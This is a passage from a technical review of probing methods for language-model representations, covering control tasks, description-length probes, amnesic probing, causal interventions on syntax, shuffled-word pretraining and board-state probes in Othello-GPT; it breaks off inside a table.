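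This objection seems right. The control score depends on how easily the probe can identify the word from the vectors, as well as on the probe itself. In ELMo, the untrained network was better for memorising, probably because it kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while the random GPT-2 kept no trained weights. So selectivity is useful for choosing between probes on the same vectors, but much less reliable for ranking layers or models.

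*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) had argued that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls. The GPT-2 result doesn't refute this, because the vectors from a network with random weights still depend on the words and so aren't fully random. But the two checks that researchers usually run can clearly give different results.

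### No more information than the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the question behind control tasks. They measure how much a representation R reveals about a property T by

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

which is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their argument then runs as follows:

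1. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S and nothing else. By the data processing inequality, the vectors can't reveal more about T than S does: I(T; BERT(S)) ≤ I(T; S).
2. Two different sentences almost never get exactly the same vectors, because the vectors consist of real numbers. In principle, then, one could work back from the vectors to the sentence.
3. The inequality therefore also applies in reverse: I(T; S) ≤ I(T; BERT(S)).
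4. The two amounts are equal.

The argument applies even to an untrained network, which contains just as much information about grammar as BERT if it gives every sentence different vectors. On this view, there is no difference between finding structure and learning the task, and researchers should always use the strongest probe they can train, since a weaker one only underestimates the information. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, given that learning words is part of knowing a language.

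The mathematics is hard to fault, but it doesn't show how easily a probe can extract the property, which is what most researchers wanted to know and was the point of Alain and Bengio's lion photograph. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future work define ease of extraction properly.

Their own experiment shows why ease can't be ignored. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, in eleven languages. In theory BERT can't do worse, because its vectors identify the word and more besides. In practice it gave more information about parts of speech in only five of the languages, since the probes had limited data to learn from. (BERT also had to cover all the languages with one model, while fastText had separate vectors for each.)

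For dependency labels, BERT did better in all eleven languages, by at most 12%, but that figure understates the gain. In English, the labels carry 4.48 bits of uncertainty. fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, leaves 1.00 bit of it, and BERT removes more than half of that remainder, leaving 0.45.

### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured ease of extraction in bits. Suppose Alice has vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the vectors, she can send very little, because Bob can work out most of them with a probe. But Bob also needs the probe, so the bits needed to describe it count toward the total.

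One method, the online code, sends the labels in portions. Alice sends the first 0.1% with no help from a probe. Both of them then train the same probe on those examples, and Alice uses its predictions to shorten the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(next portion of labels | their vectors),

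where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first portion, and p_θᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i portions. A label costs 1 bit if the probe gave it a probability of one half, and about 0.01 bits if the probability was 99%. A probe that learns the task from few examples therefore produces a short code.

The other method, the variational code, charges for the probe directly:

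L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} [ Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ].

The first term is the description length of the probe's weights, which is small for a simple probe. Here α is a distribution over weights fixed in advance, and β is the distribution that training produces. The second term is the description length of the labels yᵢ given the vectors xᵢ, averaged over weights θ drawn from β.

Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. The table gives accuracy in percent and the length of the online code in thousands of bits. Without a probe, the labels would take about 5,100 thousand bits to encode.

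| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the context-free layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was about 75% longer. The random tags also needed a larger probe. On the first contextual layer, the variational method, which removes unneeded units as it trains, left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

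Description length ranks the first contextual layer ahead of the second, while selectivity ranks the second ahead. The gap in description length was stable over five random starting points, while the order by accuracy changed. The two measures disagree because selectivity is higher when a layer makes words hard to identify. Using bits doesn't cause the disagreement, since the second layer also has by far the longer code for random tags, and subtracting the code length for real tags from it would favour the second layer again. Making words hard to identify shouldn't count in a layer's favour when the question is where parts of speech are easiest to extract.

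Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose upper layers had random weights. For semantic roles, the online code took 381,000 bits with context-free vectors, 365,000 with the random network and 212,000 with the trained one. The random network therefore achieved only about 9% of the trained network's reduction in bits, compared with 57% under the variational code. Voita and Titov stress that both codes show training helps, but the two codes give very different estimates of how much.

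### Working from the neighbouring words

Control tasks test whether a probe has memorised single words. A probe could also learn grammar from word combinations, if each word's vector also encodes the words nearby. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes to predict a word's neighbours from its vector alone, choosing from 8,282 words. The table gives accuracy in percent on the best layer for each position.

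| Word to identify | BERT, best layer | ELMo, best layer | ELMo, context-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 62.3 | 43.7 | 12.1 |
| Previous word | 51.2 | 43.9 | 11.3 |
| Two words away | 24.2 | 21.5 | 7.6 |
| Three words away | 14.7 | 12.8 | 5.6 |

This leads them to the context-only hypothesis, that the probe learns its task using only the identities of neighbouring words. They argue that none of the usual baselines can rule it out. Random labels and context-free vectors don't involve the neighbours. An untrained network does mix in the neighbours, but a trained one might outperform it only because it encodes the same context in a form the probe can use more easily.

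They also question limiting the probe's training data. BERT's context-free vectors did better than its sixth layer when the probe had up to 512 examples for finding dependency edges, or up to 1,024 for labelling them. With so few examples, a probe seems to learn simple cues first, such as the label that goes with "the", and these are clearest in vectors that identify the word exactly. Zhang and Bowman had found that trained networks gained a larger lead when the probe had fewer labelled examples, but they measured that lead against an untrained network rather than context-free vectors.

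Layers 2 and 3 of BERT best preserve a word's immediate neighbours, while words two or three places away are clearest around layers 5 and 6. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that this alone could produce the apparent pipeline, since parsing needs a wider stretch of text than tagging.

The strict version of the hypothesis does not easily explain why Zhang and Bowman's trained networks tagged better than untrained ones despite keeping a poorer record of neighbouring words. A defender could reply that the trained networks kept a more useful summary of the context, but a summary that keeps what matters for grammar and drops the rest is already close to what people mean by linguistic structure.

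The vectors do seem to keep information selectively. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and tested each word's vector for properties of the other words. They chose the sentences so that fixed word vectors would give no clue. From the vector for "questioned", a probe could predict almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, in BERT, ELMo and GPT alike. From BERT's vectors for the other words, a probe could predict the subject's gender with only around 75% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Klafka and Ettinger found that the vectors encoded general properties like these more robustly than the identity of the word, a pattern that a plain copy of the neighbours would not produce.

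### Categories that nobody labelled

Another way to stop a probe from learning the categories is never to show them to it. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, trained probes only on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phrase names an entity. The probe had to reach each "yes" through one of N = 32 unnamed classes:

P(yes | x) = σ( log Σᵢ exp(Wᵢx) ),

where x is the probe's input and each Wᵢ gives the score for one class. Two extra terms in training encouraged the probe to use many classes overall but to put each example firmly in one. Nothing told it what the classes should be. Michael and colleagues then compared them with the categories that linguists use.

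ELMo's vectors produced a clear class for people, matching the human label with an F1 of 81, compared with 48 for BERT. BERT's vectors separated out dates, with an F1 of 70, compared with 38 for ELMo. Events, laws and languages hardly emerged in either. Both models' vectors also separated numbers up to about seven from larger ones, a distinction absent from the human labels. BERT's context-free vectors gave classes with almost no relation to the human categories, so the classes from the contextual vectors weren't just lists of similar words.

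This is stronger evidence than an ordinary probing score, because the probe couldn't have learned "person" from the labels. But it covers far less. On entities as a whole, BERT scored about 50 with this method and 87 when the probe was trained on the full labels. Michael and colleagues note that the method can miss structure that is there, so BERT may still distinguish events from laws even though the method found no class for events.

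### Controls and encoding probes in 2026

Control tasks are still used, though the models they were designed for have been superseded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as a standard check and says high selectivity means that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That claim is too strong, because a selective probe could still be relying on neighbouring words.

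The better recent studies assign random labels according to whatever their own probe could memorise. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B as they worked through problems step by step. They copied single vectors from these runs into runs where the model had to answer at once, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained a linear probe to predict from a vector whether copying it would work. Vectors from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. They therefore assigned the random labels by position instead of by word.

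The probe's score is how often it ranks a successful vector above an unsuccessful one, where guessing gives 0.5. Over 25 tasks, the probe for Llama averaged 0.84 and the control averaged 0.62, a difference, or selectivity, of 0.22. For Qwen, the selectivity was 0.20, but on one task about judging causes, its probe did slightly worse than its control.

*Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, assigns each question one fixed random answer as a control. Selectivity was above 25% at one position in the models and below 10% at another, and the researchers conclude that the second position holds no information specific to the answer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between examples. Its control probes did no better than guessing, while most of the real probes were close to perfect.

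Control tasks don't suit every experiment. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how language models count the letters in a word, leaves them out because its training and test words don't overlap, so memorising labels wouldn't help the probe. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) used them even for short word sequences that never appeared in the probe's training data. The control score for these sequences was below zero, so selectivity came out higher than the real score. The same study followed two Pythia models through training and found that selectivity for two properties of dependencies rose steadily but stayed negative. The final value alone would not have shown that training was making these properties easier to decode.

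*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction of probing with an encoding probe, which uses linear regression to reconstruct the model's vector for a word from known features of that word. It measures the contribution of each set of features by removing the set, fitting the regression again, and calculating how much more of the vectors' variation goes unexplained. This puts the contributions on a common scale, unlike probe accuracies on different tasks. In the speech model wav2vec 2.0, for example, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but the features for sounds contributed more to the vectors than the speaker's identity did.

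For BERT, Shen and colleagues represented words with fixed fastText vectors and syntax with a set of features that included part of speech and depth in the parse tree. Removing only the syntactic features made the reconstruction worse, though removing the word features made it worse still. They conclude that BERT's syntax isn't just a by-product of word identity.

The ranking of words above syntax is uncertain because the word features had 100 dimensions, and cutting them to 25 in a check on wav2vec 2.0 removed over 40% of their contribution. Some of the contribution credited to syntax could also be word order, because the syntactic set included the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, and BERT receives each word's position as input. Separating the two would take another run with position and length in their own set.

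## Do models need and use the structure that probes find?

To test whether a model uses a property that probes can decode, researchers change the model's vectors and check whether its predictions change as expected. These interventions show that models use some of what probes find, but a high probing score is a poor guide to which properties matter. Whether a model could predict words well without any linguistic structure is a separate question that is harder to settle.

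### Correcting an LSTM's agreement errors

In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the verb has to agree with "estimate", although three words separate them. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how a two-layer LSTM language model handles such sentences. They trained probes to predict from the network's state at each word whether the verb should be singular or plural. In sentences where the network later gave the wrong verb form a higher probability, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

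They therefore intervened at that point:

1. Stop the network after the subject and apply the probe to its state.
2. Compare the probe's prediction with the correct answer, and calculate which small change to the state would reduce the error.
3. Make that change, h_new = h − 0.5 · ∂E/∂h, where h is the state and E is the probe's error, and let the network continue with the rest of the sentence.

The network's accuracy on the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, while the probabilities of the other words barely changed. The test has only 41 normal sentences, so this gain is only three more correct verbs. The 369 nonsense versions, which replace words with random ones of the same grammatical type, are a better test. Accuracy on these rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, a gain of 18 sentences. The direction the probe found does seem to influence the verb, although most of the errors remained.

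### Properties that the task doesn't need

A network can also encode a property that doesn't help with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense on new sentences, half of them in the present.

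The probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy from an LSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence. When the LSTM was trained on the same amount of ordinary data, the probe's accuracy was 82.9%. Results were similar when the probe identified whether the subject or object was singular or plural. Memorised words can't explain these scores, because the probe's training and test sentences expressed the property with different words.

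Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random starting vectors instead, probe accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for networks trained on the full data. That is still above the 50% expected from guessing, and accuracy was again almost the same whether or not the training task could use tense.

They also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at a random place in half of the strings, as noise. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. The probe was less accurate on smaller networks, even though they did the task equally well, so spare capacity may be one reason networks keep useless information.

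None of these networks learned to predict words. Tense is clearly useful to a language model, since it helps in predicting whether the next word is "walk" or "walked". The study shows that decoding a property from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it, but it doesn't show that language models ignore the properties that probes find in them.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested word prediction directly, by removing a property from BERT's vectors and measuring the damage. The procedure has four steps:

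1. Train a linear probe for the property on the vectors from BERT's top layer.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until the probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the remaining vectors to BERT's output layer and count how often it predicts the right word.

For a single direction w, removal means

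h_new = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w.

If w is (1, 0), for example, the vector (3, 5) becomes (0, 5). The probe's weighted sum is then zero for every word, so it can no longer distinguish between them. The repetition is necessary because other directions may carry the same property. For a property with 41 labels, each round removes up to 41 directions.

Removing anything from a vector could harm prediction, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They ran the experiment with the word visible to BERT and with it hidden. BERT names a visible word correctly 94% of the time, mostly by copying it, so the hidden-word version is closer to what BERT learned to do in training. The table gives the hidden-word results in percent. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 57% of the hidden words correctly.

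| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 820 | 71.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 675 | 78.3 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 240 | 84.4 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Entity type | 95 | 90.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
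| End of a phrase | 52 | 83.2 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The clearest comparison is between phrase starts and the 12 parts of speech. A probe could decode both with about 85% accuracy, but removing phrase starts lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by less than 1 point, while removing parts of speech lowered it by 24. In the version with visible words, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in BERT's accuracy was only about 0.09. With six properties, only a very strong correlation would have been distinguishable from chance, so the direct comparison is better evidence that decodability doesn't predict importance.

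Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the table can't be used to rank the properties by importance, because removing more directions always did more damage in both versions of the experiment. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing dependency labels from the vectors of hidden words left almost nothing of those vectors, and random removal did exactly as much harm.

As another check, they gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. For hidden words, this brought accuracy to at least its original level for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 20.5%. They take a full recovery as a sign that the procedure removed little else that mattered. But the check is not very strict, because a hidden word's label is a clue that BERT didn't originally have. With the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 66.5%, well above its original level.

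BERT seems to use parts of speech mainly to choose function words. Without this information, its accuracy on hidden conjunctions such as "and" fell from 78% to 4%, and on determiners from 82% to 17%. Its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, it then predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of".

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from lower layers and then ran the layers above on the result. When words were hidden, removing phrase boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers, which suggests that BERT uses them there and no longer needs them at the top. Removing parts of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could decode them well only towards the top. When words were visible, removing parts of speech did the most harm at layer 11, although the pipeline order puts them early. The layer where a property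 is easiest to decode is therefore not necessarily the one where BERT depends on it most.

### Removing less

Removing hundreds of directions is a crude way to remove one property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two more precise methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average vector of all other words to the average vector of the words with that label. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. Both methods needed to remove 41 directions for dependency labels, compared with 779 in the paper's rerun of the original method.

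The table gives BERT's accuracy on visible words, in percent. The numbers in brackets show its accuracy when the same number of random directions was removed instead. With nothing removed, its accuracy was 94.1%.

| Property | Original method, rerun | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
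| Part of speech, 12 labels | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In the rerun of the original method, removing random directions hurt BERT's performance more than removing the chosen ones for two of the three properties, so the huge losses for those two are not evidence that BERT uses them. With the newer methods, removing random directions had almost no effect, while removing the chosen ones had a clear effect. This makes the case that BERT uses these properties stronger, even though the losses are much smaller. For example, removing dependency labels lowered performance by 7 to 15 points, compared with more than 85 under the original method.

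The order also changed, and the 45 parts of speech now matter most, ahead of dependency labels. But these results are for words BERT can see, so they reveal more about how it identifies a given word than how it predicts a missing one.

### Changing the grammar of current models

Another approach is to replace a property instead of removing it. *Distributed alignment search* takes two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect and copies part of one sentence's vector into the other. If b is the vector to change, s is the vector from the other sentence, and a is a direction of length 1, the new vector is

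b_new = b + (s · a − b · a) a.

The resulting vector matches s along the direction a and matches b in every other direction. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only a, so that the model's next word becomes the one that fits the other sentence. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, describes an earlier comparison in which this method was the most effective for syntax.

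In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) applied this method to sentences in which a word appears away from its usual place. "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him", but "I know who the man liked" is complete because "who" is the object. If we copy the model's activations along the right direction from the second sentence into the first, the model should favour a full stop over "him".

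A direction trained to cause a change will often cause it on similar sentences, so success there is weak evidence. Boguraev and colleagues ran a more demanding test on Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights. They trained directions on some of seven constructions, such as "It was the boy that the man liked", and tested them on the rest. As controls, they also tried the directions on subject-verb agreement and on a task with the same next words but no displaced object. In single-clause sentences, the effect was significantly stronger on the untrained constructions than on either control, at every position they tested.

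So these models seem to use something common to all seven constructions, though it is less abstract than the rule in most grammars. The effect was stronger when the displaced object was a person in both sentences or a thing in both, and it did not seem to carry over between one-clause and two-clause sentences.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) extended the test to fifteen languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion weights. They trained a direction in one language and used it in another, for subject-verb agreement, displaced objects and the gender of pronouns. For instance, a direction trained on "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are" might change the model's next word in Italian from "è" to "sono".

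Directions found in one language worked better in other languages than on the controls, in which the answers were unrelated words or the sentences tested a different construction. For all three constructions, the effect was stronger between languages with similar grammar. This makes it unlikely that the directions merely link words to their translations. The amount of training text in each language didn't seem to explain the differences, but that comparison covers only 7 to 13 languages in one model.

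Both studies used sentences built from templates and changed single features. They show that models use information about number, gender and displaced objects, but the multilingual study notes that the method doesn't reveal the whole mechanism behind such a feature. Neither study changed a whole parse tree of the kind the structural probe recovers.

### Does good prediction require linguistic structure?

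In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) asked whether a model must rediscover linguistic structure to predict well. Alternatively, large networks may have spare capacity and learn grammar as a by-product. If so, cutting a network down to what it needs for prediction should remove the grammar.

They did this by pruning. After training a network, they deleted some of its weights, reset the others to their starting values, and trained it again. They pruned a model that gives each word one fixed vector, a small version of RoBERTa, and CoVe. In all three, they could delete up to about 60% of the weights with little loss of performance on the original task.

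In most cases, probe scores fell as deleting weights made the network worse at its task. Part-of-speech scores fell slowly, and phrase-labelling scores fell faster. This fits the hypothesis that the network needs grammatical structure for its task but doesn't establish it, because deleting enough weights could damage prediction and grammar separately.

CoVe, which learned to translate, was the exception. Among the best CoVe networks, translation quality was not significantly related to any of the four probe scores. Nikoulina and colleagues suggest that these networks all had more information than the probes needed.

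Nikoulina and colleagues also gave CoVe an extra training goal that pushed the angles between the vectors of nearby words towards random values. Some of these networks translated nearly as well as the best ones but had mediocre structural-probe scores. This suggests that a network can perform its task well with less grammar in the form that the probe detects. The researchers are cautious about this interpretation because the half of the network that produces the German could have made up for damage to the half they probed.

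### A theorem and its conditions

Nikoulina and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that a model without linguistic information can't predict at its best. Let W be a sentence, Wᵢ one of its words, x the vector from which the model predicts that word, and T an annotation of the sentence, such as its parts of speech. As before, H measures the information in a variable and I the information that two variables share. The theorem uses two ratios:

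ρ = I(T; W) / H(W) and σ = I(Wᵢ; x) / H(W).

The first is the share of the sentence's information that the annotation captures. The second compares the vector's information about one word with the information in the whole sentence. The next step replaces x with a vector z that contains no information about T.

1. Both T and z come from the sentence and have no information in common, so together they can't hold more than the sentence does: H(T) + H(z) ≤ H(W).
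2. The sentence fully determines the annotation, so H(T) = ρH(W). This leaves H(z) ≤ (1 − ρ)H(W).
3. The vector z can't reveal more about the word than it contains, so I(Wᵢ; z) ≤ (1 − ρ)H(W).
4. The original vector revealed σH(W). The loss is therefore at least (ρ + σ − 1)H(W).

The model's prediction error increases by roughly the amount of this information loss if the output layer adapts well to the new vectors.

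The proof assumes that each sentence has exactly one correct annotation and that z retains no trace of it, even one that a linear probe would miss. Its most demanding condition is that ρ + σ must exceed 1, since otherwise the guaranteed loss is zero or negative. σ is usually small because one word holds only a small part of the information in a sentence. If a sentence had 20 independent and equally informative words, σ could be at most 0.05, so ρ would have to exceed 0.95. Nikoulina and colleagues estimated ρ at about 0.2 for entity labels and 0.3 to 0.4 for parts of speech, so the theorem, though valid, doesn't guarantee any loss for ordinary sentences with these annotations.

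The argument also isn't specific to grammar, since it applies to any annotation that captures enough of the text, including an arbitrary code for each word. It concerns information in the sense of Pimentel and colleagues, which even an untrained network can preserve in full, so it can't show that a good model makes grammar easy to decode.

The experiments that accompany the theorem are more useful. Nikoulina and colleagues removed annotations from BERT by repeated projection and let the output layer adapt. The prediction error rose by 0.13 for entity labels, 0.54 for 17 parts of speech and 0.87 for a set of 48. These increases follow the same order as ρ. However, they did not remove random directions for comparison, so general damage may have caused some of the increase.

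### Training on shuffled sentences

A model trained on text without normal word order should have little chance to learn English syntax. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained versions of RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia with the words shuffled within each sentence, so that "Anna sold the car" might become "car the Anna sold". For comparison, they trained another version on words drawn at random from the whole corpus, which also removes information about which words occur together.

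They then fine-tuned the models, training them further on particular tasks with sentences in normal order. They also tested the models without fine-tuning, by using parsing probes and by checking whether the models gave a correct word a higher probability than an incorrect one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (fine-tuned) | 86.1 | 82.6 | 71.9 |
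| Do two sentences with similar words mean the same? (fine-tuned) | 94.5 | 89.7 | 58.6 |
| Parse-tree links, non-linear probe | 87.0 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Parse-tree links, linear probe | 66.5 | 57.2 | 57.3 |
| Verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences | 91.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| Constructed pairs of correct and incorrect sentences | 88.1 | 70.7 | 50.1 |

Shuffling the words in the pretraining sentences lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points on average across the fine-tuned tasks scored by accuracy. Sinha and colleagues conclude that information about which words occur together largely explains the success of such models, and the evidence for this is good on these tasks. The drop was small partly because the models could learn word order during fine-tuning. When they shuffled the fine-tuning sentences too, accuracy dropped noticeably on most tasks.

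*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) points to another reason. A language model can often work out the order of a sentence from its words alone, and restoring that order recovers most or all of the accuracy lost to shuffling on similar tasks. Because the language model had learned from text in normal order, the result shows that order adds little information for these tasks, but it doesn't show that a model can do without learning order.

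Shuffling did far more harm on the tasks in the bottom two rows of the table, which are closest to predicting words in normal text. On verb agreement, the shuffled model was only 9 points above guessing. So these results don't contradict the idea that good prediction of normal text requires some grammar. They cast more doubt on parsing probes, because a non-linear probe recovered about 80% of parse-tree links from a model trained on random words, which had no syntax to learn from.

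### Traces of word order

In a reply, *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) argued that the shuffled text still contained clues to the original order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before RoBERTa split them into pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order. In short sentences, some neighbouring words end up next to each other again by chance. Sentence length is another clue, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

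Ravishankar and colleagues looked for the effects of these clues in the vectors that RoBERTa learns for each position in a text. In models trained on shuffled text, nearby positions had similar vectors, as they do after normal training. In small models they trained themselves, the pattern was weaker when they shuffled pieces of words instead of whole words, and it vanished when they shuffled words across the whole corpus. The models must therefore have learned something from the shuffled text about which positions are close together.

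They also trained a linear probe to tell which of two words comes first in a normal sentence. It scored about 81% with the normal model, 65% to 72% with the fully shuffled one, and close to 50% with a model that received no positions. This is weaker evidence that the first two models learned English word order than it seems, because they receive each word's position as input and the probe could be picking that up.

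They also argue that Sinha and colleagues had chosen tasks that depend little on word order. In the Winograd sentence "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader has to know who did the explaining to work out who "he" is. On WinoGrande, a set of such sentences filtered to remove easy clues, the normal model scored 62.9% and the shuffled one 55.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Shuffling lowered the score by about 12 points on a reading test with similar filtering, but by only 2 on a test of choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event.

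## Board states and maps in models trained on moves and routes

A text depends on more than grammar; a list of chess moves also depends on where the pieces stand. To test whether prediction produces a world model, researchers have trained transformers on games, routes and orbits, where the true state is known at every step.

### Why prediction might require a hidden state

Suppose that some process produces a sequence of symbols, and that its current state s contains everything from the past that affects what comes next. The best possible prediction is then

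P(next | past) = Σ_s P(next | s) P(s | past).

The predictor computes the probability of each state given the symbols so far, P(s | past), then averages the states' next-symbol distributions, weighted by these probabilities. The list of state probabilities is called the belief state.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and starts again. A reader who joins at an unknown point can update the belief state after each symbol:

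| Symbols seen | Next step prints 0 | Next step prints 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In general, if η is the belief state and x the new symbol, the update is

η_new = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾),

where the table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of printing x while moving from each state to each other state.

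The chance that the next symbol is 0 is one half both before any symbols have appeared and after "1, 0", but the belief states differ. If the next symbol is 0, the chance of another 0 is 1/3 in the first case and zero in the second. A predictor that ignored the difference between the belief states would lose accuracy a step later, so training on the next symbol alone could lead a model to keep information about the more distant future.

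A predictor can still do without tracking the state s if the last few symbols are enough to determine the prediction, or if most states allow the same next symbols. For example, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random without seeing the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

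The argument also concerns the best possible predictor, and one that is good but not optimal may use rough rules. Shai and colleagues note that the proof covers networks with a running memory, such as LSTMs, so for transformers the conclusion is a hypothesis to test.

### Belief states in a transformer's vectors

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers represent belief states, using artificial processes with three to five hidden states. In one of these, Mess3, each belief state is a set of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear probe to predict the three probabilities from its final 64-number vectors. The probe's outputs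 reproduced the fractal.

A flexible enough map could force data into a chosen shape, so the researchers also tried shuffling which belief state went with which sequence. The best map then sent every point to the middle of the triangle. With the correct pairing, a probe fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the rest, and the fractal became clearer during training.

A second process prints two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. No single layer of the transformer contained their full arrangement, but a probe could recover it from all the layers together. The distances between the recovered points matched the distances between the true belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the differences in next-symbol predictions only loosely (R² = 0.31). The transformer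 had therefore kept distinctions that weren't necessary for predicting the next symbol.

These results are good evidence that belief states can be decoded from small transformers. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the transformers use these states to update their predictions. They point out that natural language has far too many possible states for a model's vectors to hold them all in this form, so a language model would have to compress them.

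### Othello-GPT

In a board game, the moves so far determine the board exactly, so the belief state is the board. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on chess games and tested them with prompts. The predicted moves suggested that the models tracked the board, but the researchers did not look for the board in the models' vectors.

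Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did so for Othello, a simpler game on an 8-by-8 board. Each move places a disc that traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs change colour, so a move can alter squares far from the one the player chose.

Li and colleagues' model, Othello-GPT, is an eight-layer transformer that receives only a list of moves such as "C4". It starts with no information about the rules, the colours or which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on about 20 million games of random legal moves and another on 80% of a collection of about 140,000 human games, mostly from championships. They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives each probe's error rates, in percent, at its best layer.

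| Network | Top predicted move is illegal | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
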